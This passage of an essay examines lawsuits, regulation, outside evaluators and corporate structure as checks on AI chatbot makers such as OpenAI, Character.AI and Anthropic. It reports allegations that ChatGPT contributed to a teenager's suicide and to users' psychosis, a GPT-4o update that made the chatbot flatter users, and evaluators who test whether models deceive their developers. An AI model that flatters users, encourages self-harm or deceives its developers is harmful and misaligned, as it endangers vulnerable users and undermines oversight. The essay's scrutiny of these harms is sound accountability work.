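Section 230 also protects OpenAI less than it protects Meta. ChatGPT generates its own replies, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that someone else wrote them.

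The Superior Court of California (2026) grouped the case with other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), and the litigation could last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead it.

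In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, announced new suits over the death of a 15-year-old boy and over the psychosis that two people say ChatGPT caused. A federal judge has declined to halt a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reports that the families do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

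Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta had just settled, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had "endangered the public" (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The states' suits could matter more to future users than the families' suits, because Meta's experience suggests that states will demand changes to the product as well as money.

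### The Character.AI settlements

Character.AI faced such suits first. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. Five months later, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s.

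In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. The suits probably helped bring about the most drastic teen protection any chatbot maker has adopted, though Character.AI also faced pressure from regulators and legislators. But the public can't enforce a private settlement. If Character.AI let teenagers back in, nobody outside the agreement could tell whether it had broken a promise to the families, whereas anyone can read the order that binds Meta. The settlement also kept an appeals court from deciding whether Conway was right.

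Lawsuits like these also come after the harm and leave much of the work to bereaved families. TIME, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had asked for a full list of the people who attended Adam Raine's memorial.

### When a behaviour document becomes evidence

Plaintiffs can use a company's behaviour document against it. The Raines' lawyers used successive versions of OpenAI's rules to argue that the company had knowingly weakened its protections.

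The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT was originally trained to refuse to discuss suicide. In May 2024, OpenAI published a Model Spec that told the model to give users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, two months before Adam died, a new version left self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) describes this change as central to the amended complaint.

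The 2024 change is easier to defend than it sounds, because a flat "I can't answer that" may leave a desperate person feeling more alone, and many clinicians would rather a chatbot listened and pointed to help. The 2025 change is harder to explain, but the lawyers' account omits another passage in the same version, noted by TIME, under which the assistant still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

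That sentence helps OpenAI rebut the charge that it dropped the rule, but it also means that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's published rule if it behaved as the family alleges. In negligence cases, American courts often let juries consider whether a company broke its own rules, although a violation isn't conclusive.

It is harder to show that the wording contributed to Adam's death. TIME reports that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred after the February change. But people in a worsening crisis may chat more regardless of the rules, and a new document doesn't change a model until the developer trains the model on it. Internal records of what OpenAI trained and when would be better evidence than the published text.

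A behaviour document can also support a claim that a company deceived its customers. Such claims can be expensive because courts may count each person misled as a separate violation. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations, and the penalty was $375 million, or $5,000 each. At that rate, a false statement that misled 1% of a million teenage users would cost $50 million.

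Companies have a legal reason to keep their commitments vague. American courts generally don't punish "puffery", meaning boasts too vague for anyone to rely on. "We care about your well-being" is probably puffery, while "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" is a statement of fact that internal documents could disprove.

OpenAI hasn't clearly followed that advice. Two months after the amended complaint, it promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, and in January 2026 it published the flat denial about time spent. But that March it said its model's rule covered only "non-beneficial" time, which is much harder to disprove. The more specific promises may have been worth the legal risk because OpenAI needed to reassure parents and people who disliked ads.

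Vague wording also offers less protection than it seems to, because a company can mislead people by what it leaves out. Zweifel-Keegan notes that New Mexico's deception case rested on Meta's "representations or omissions". A company that says little about dependence while its own research links heavy use to loneliness could still face a deception claim. California also requires makers of companion chatbots to publish their procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, so they can't avoid the risk of a claim on that subject by saying nothing.

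### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Courts usually see a company's internal evidence years late. Outsiders with access to the company could see it much sooner, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders access in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

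| | Meta's auditor | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Court order, for five years | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements |
| Access | "Expansive", to check compliance with the order | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each group |
| Who gets the findings | State attorneys general | The public | The public |
| Company's control over reports | Possible claims of legal privilege | Narrow redactions but no veto | Redaction of confidential material and requests for delay |

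Anthropic's evaluators can tell the public more than Meta's auditor can. Meta's auditor works with a committee of six attorneys general, who decide what to do with its reports. One of Anthropic's evaluators, METR, can publish unwelcome findings about the company on its own. METR has the most favorable terms, and Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

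However, the auditor has the stronger position in a dispute. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and Meta can't dismiss its auditor until the five years are up. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangement, so evaluators who want to keep their access may hesitate to criticise a company harshly.

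These evaluators also mostly study dangers other than harm to users' well-being. METR is best known for measuring how much work AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive their developers. Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Transluce's work comes closest to users' well-being, because it has developed ways to find ordinary-looking prompts that lead models to give disturbing replies, including some that encourage self-harm. But users can also become dependent on a chatbot, and to investigate that, an evaluator would need to know who keeps coming back and how they are doing months later.

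An evaluator with employee-like access could search a company's A/B tests for changes that made people less dependent but lowered return visits, then check which ones the company launched. Anthropic or OpenAI could add this task to an existing agreement without a new law, but would have to hire or give access to both people who understand loneliness and people who understand models.

### Expert councils and corporate structure

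Advisers have had some influence at OpenAI. When the company created its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, it said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. In January 2026, its well-being advisers opposed a plan to allow erotic chats. Their opposition may have strengthened the case against the plan, but OpenAI didn't shelve it until March, after some employees and investors had also objected.

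Boards have more power than advisers. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. To win the approval of Delaware's and California's attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to let a safety committee halt the release of a model and to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

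A committee that can stop a launch could have blocked the GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flatter users, but it is much less likely to notice a growth target. OpenAI completed its restructuring in the same month as the "Code Orange" and its target for daily users.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in it can choose most of its directors. The trust was already in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, so having a trust didn't make the promise permanent, although the trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons.

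Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not customers, can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. They need to hold at least 2% of the shares, which would cost $20 billion at OpenAI's hoped-for valuation of $1 trillion. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. The planned share offerings would therefore let many more investors enforce OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated purposes, though most investors buy shares because they want the company to grow.
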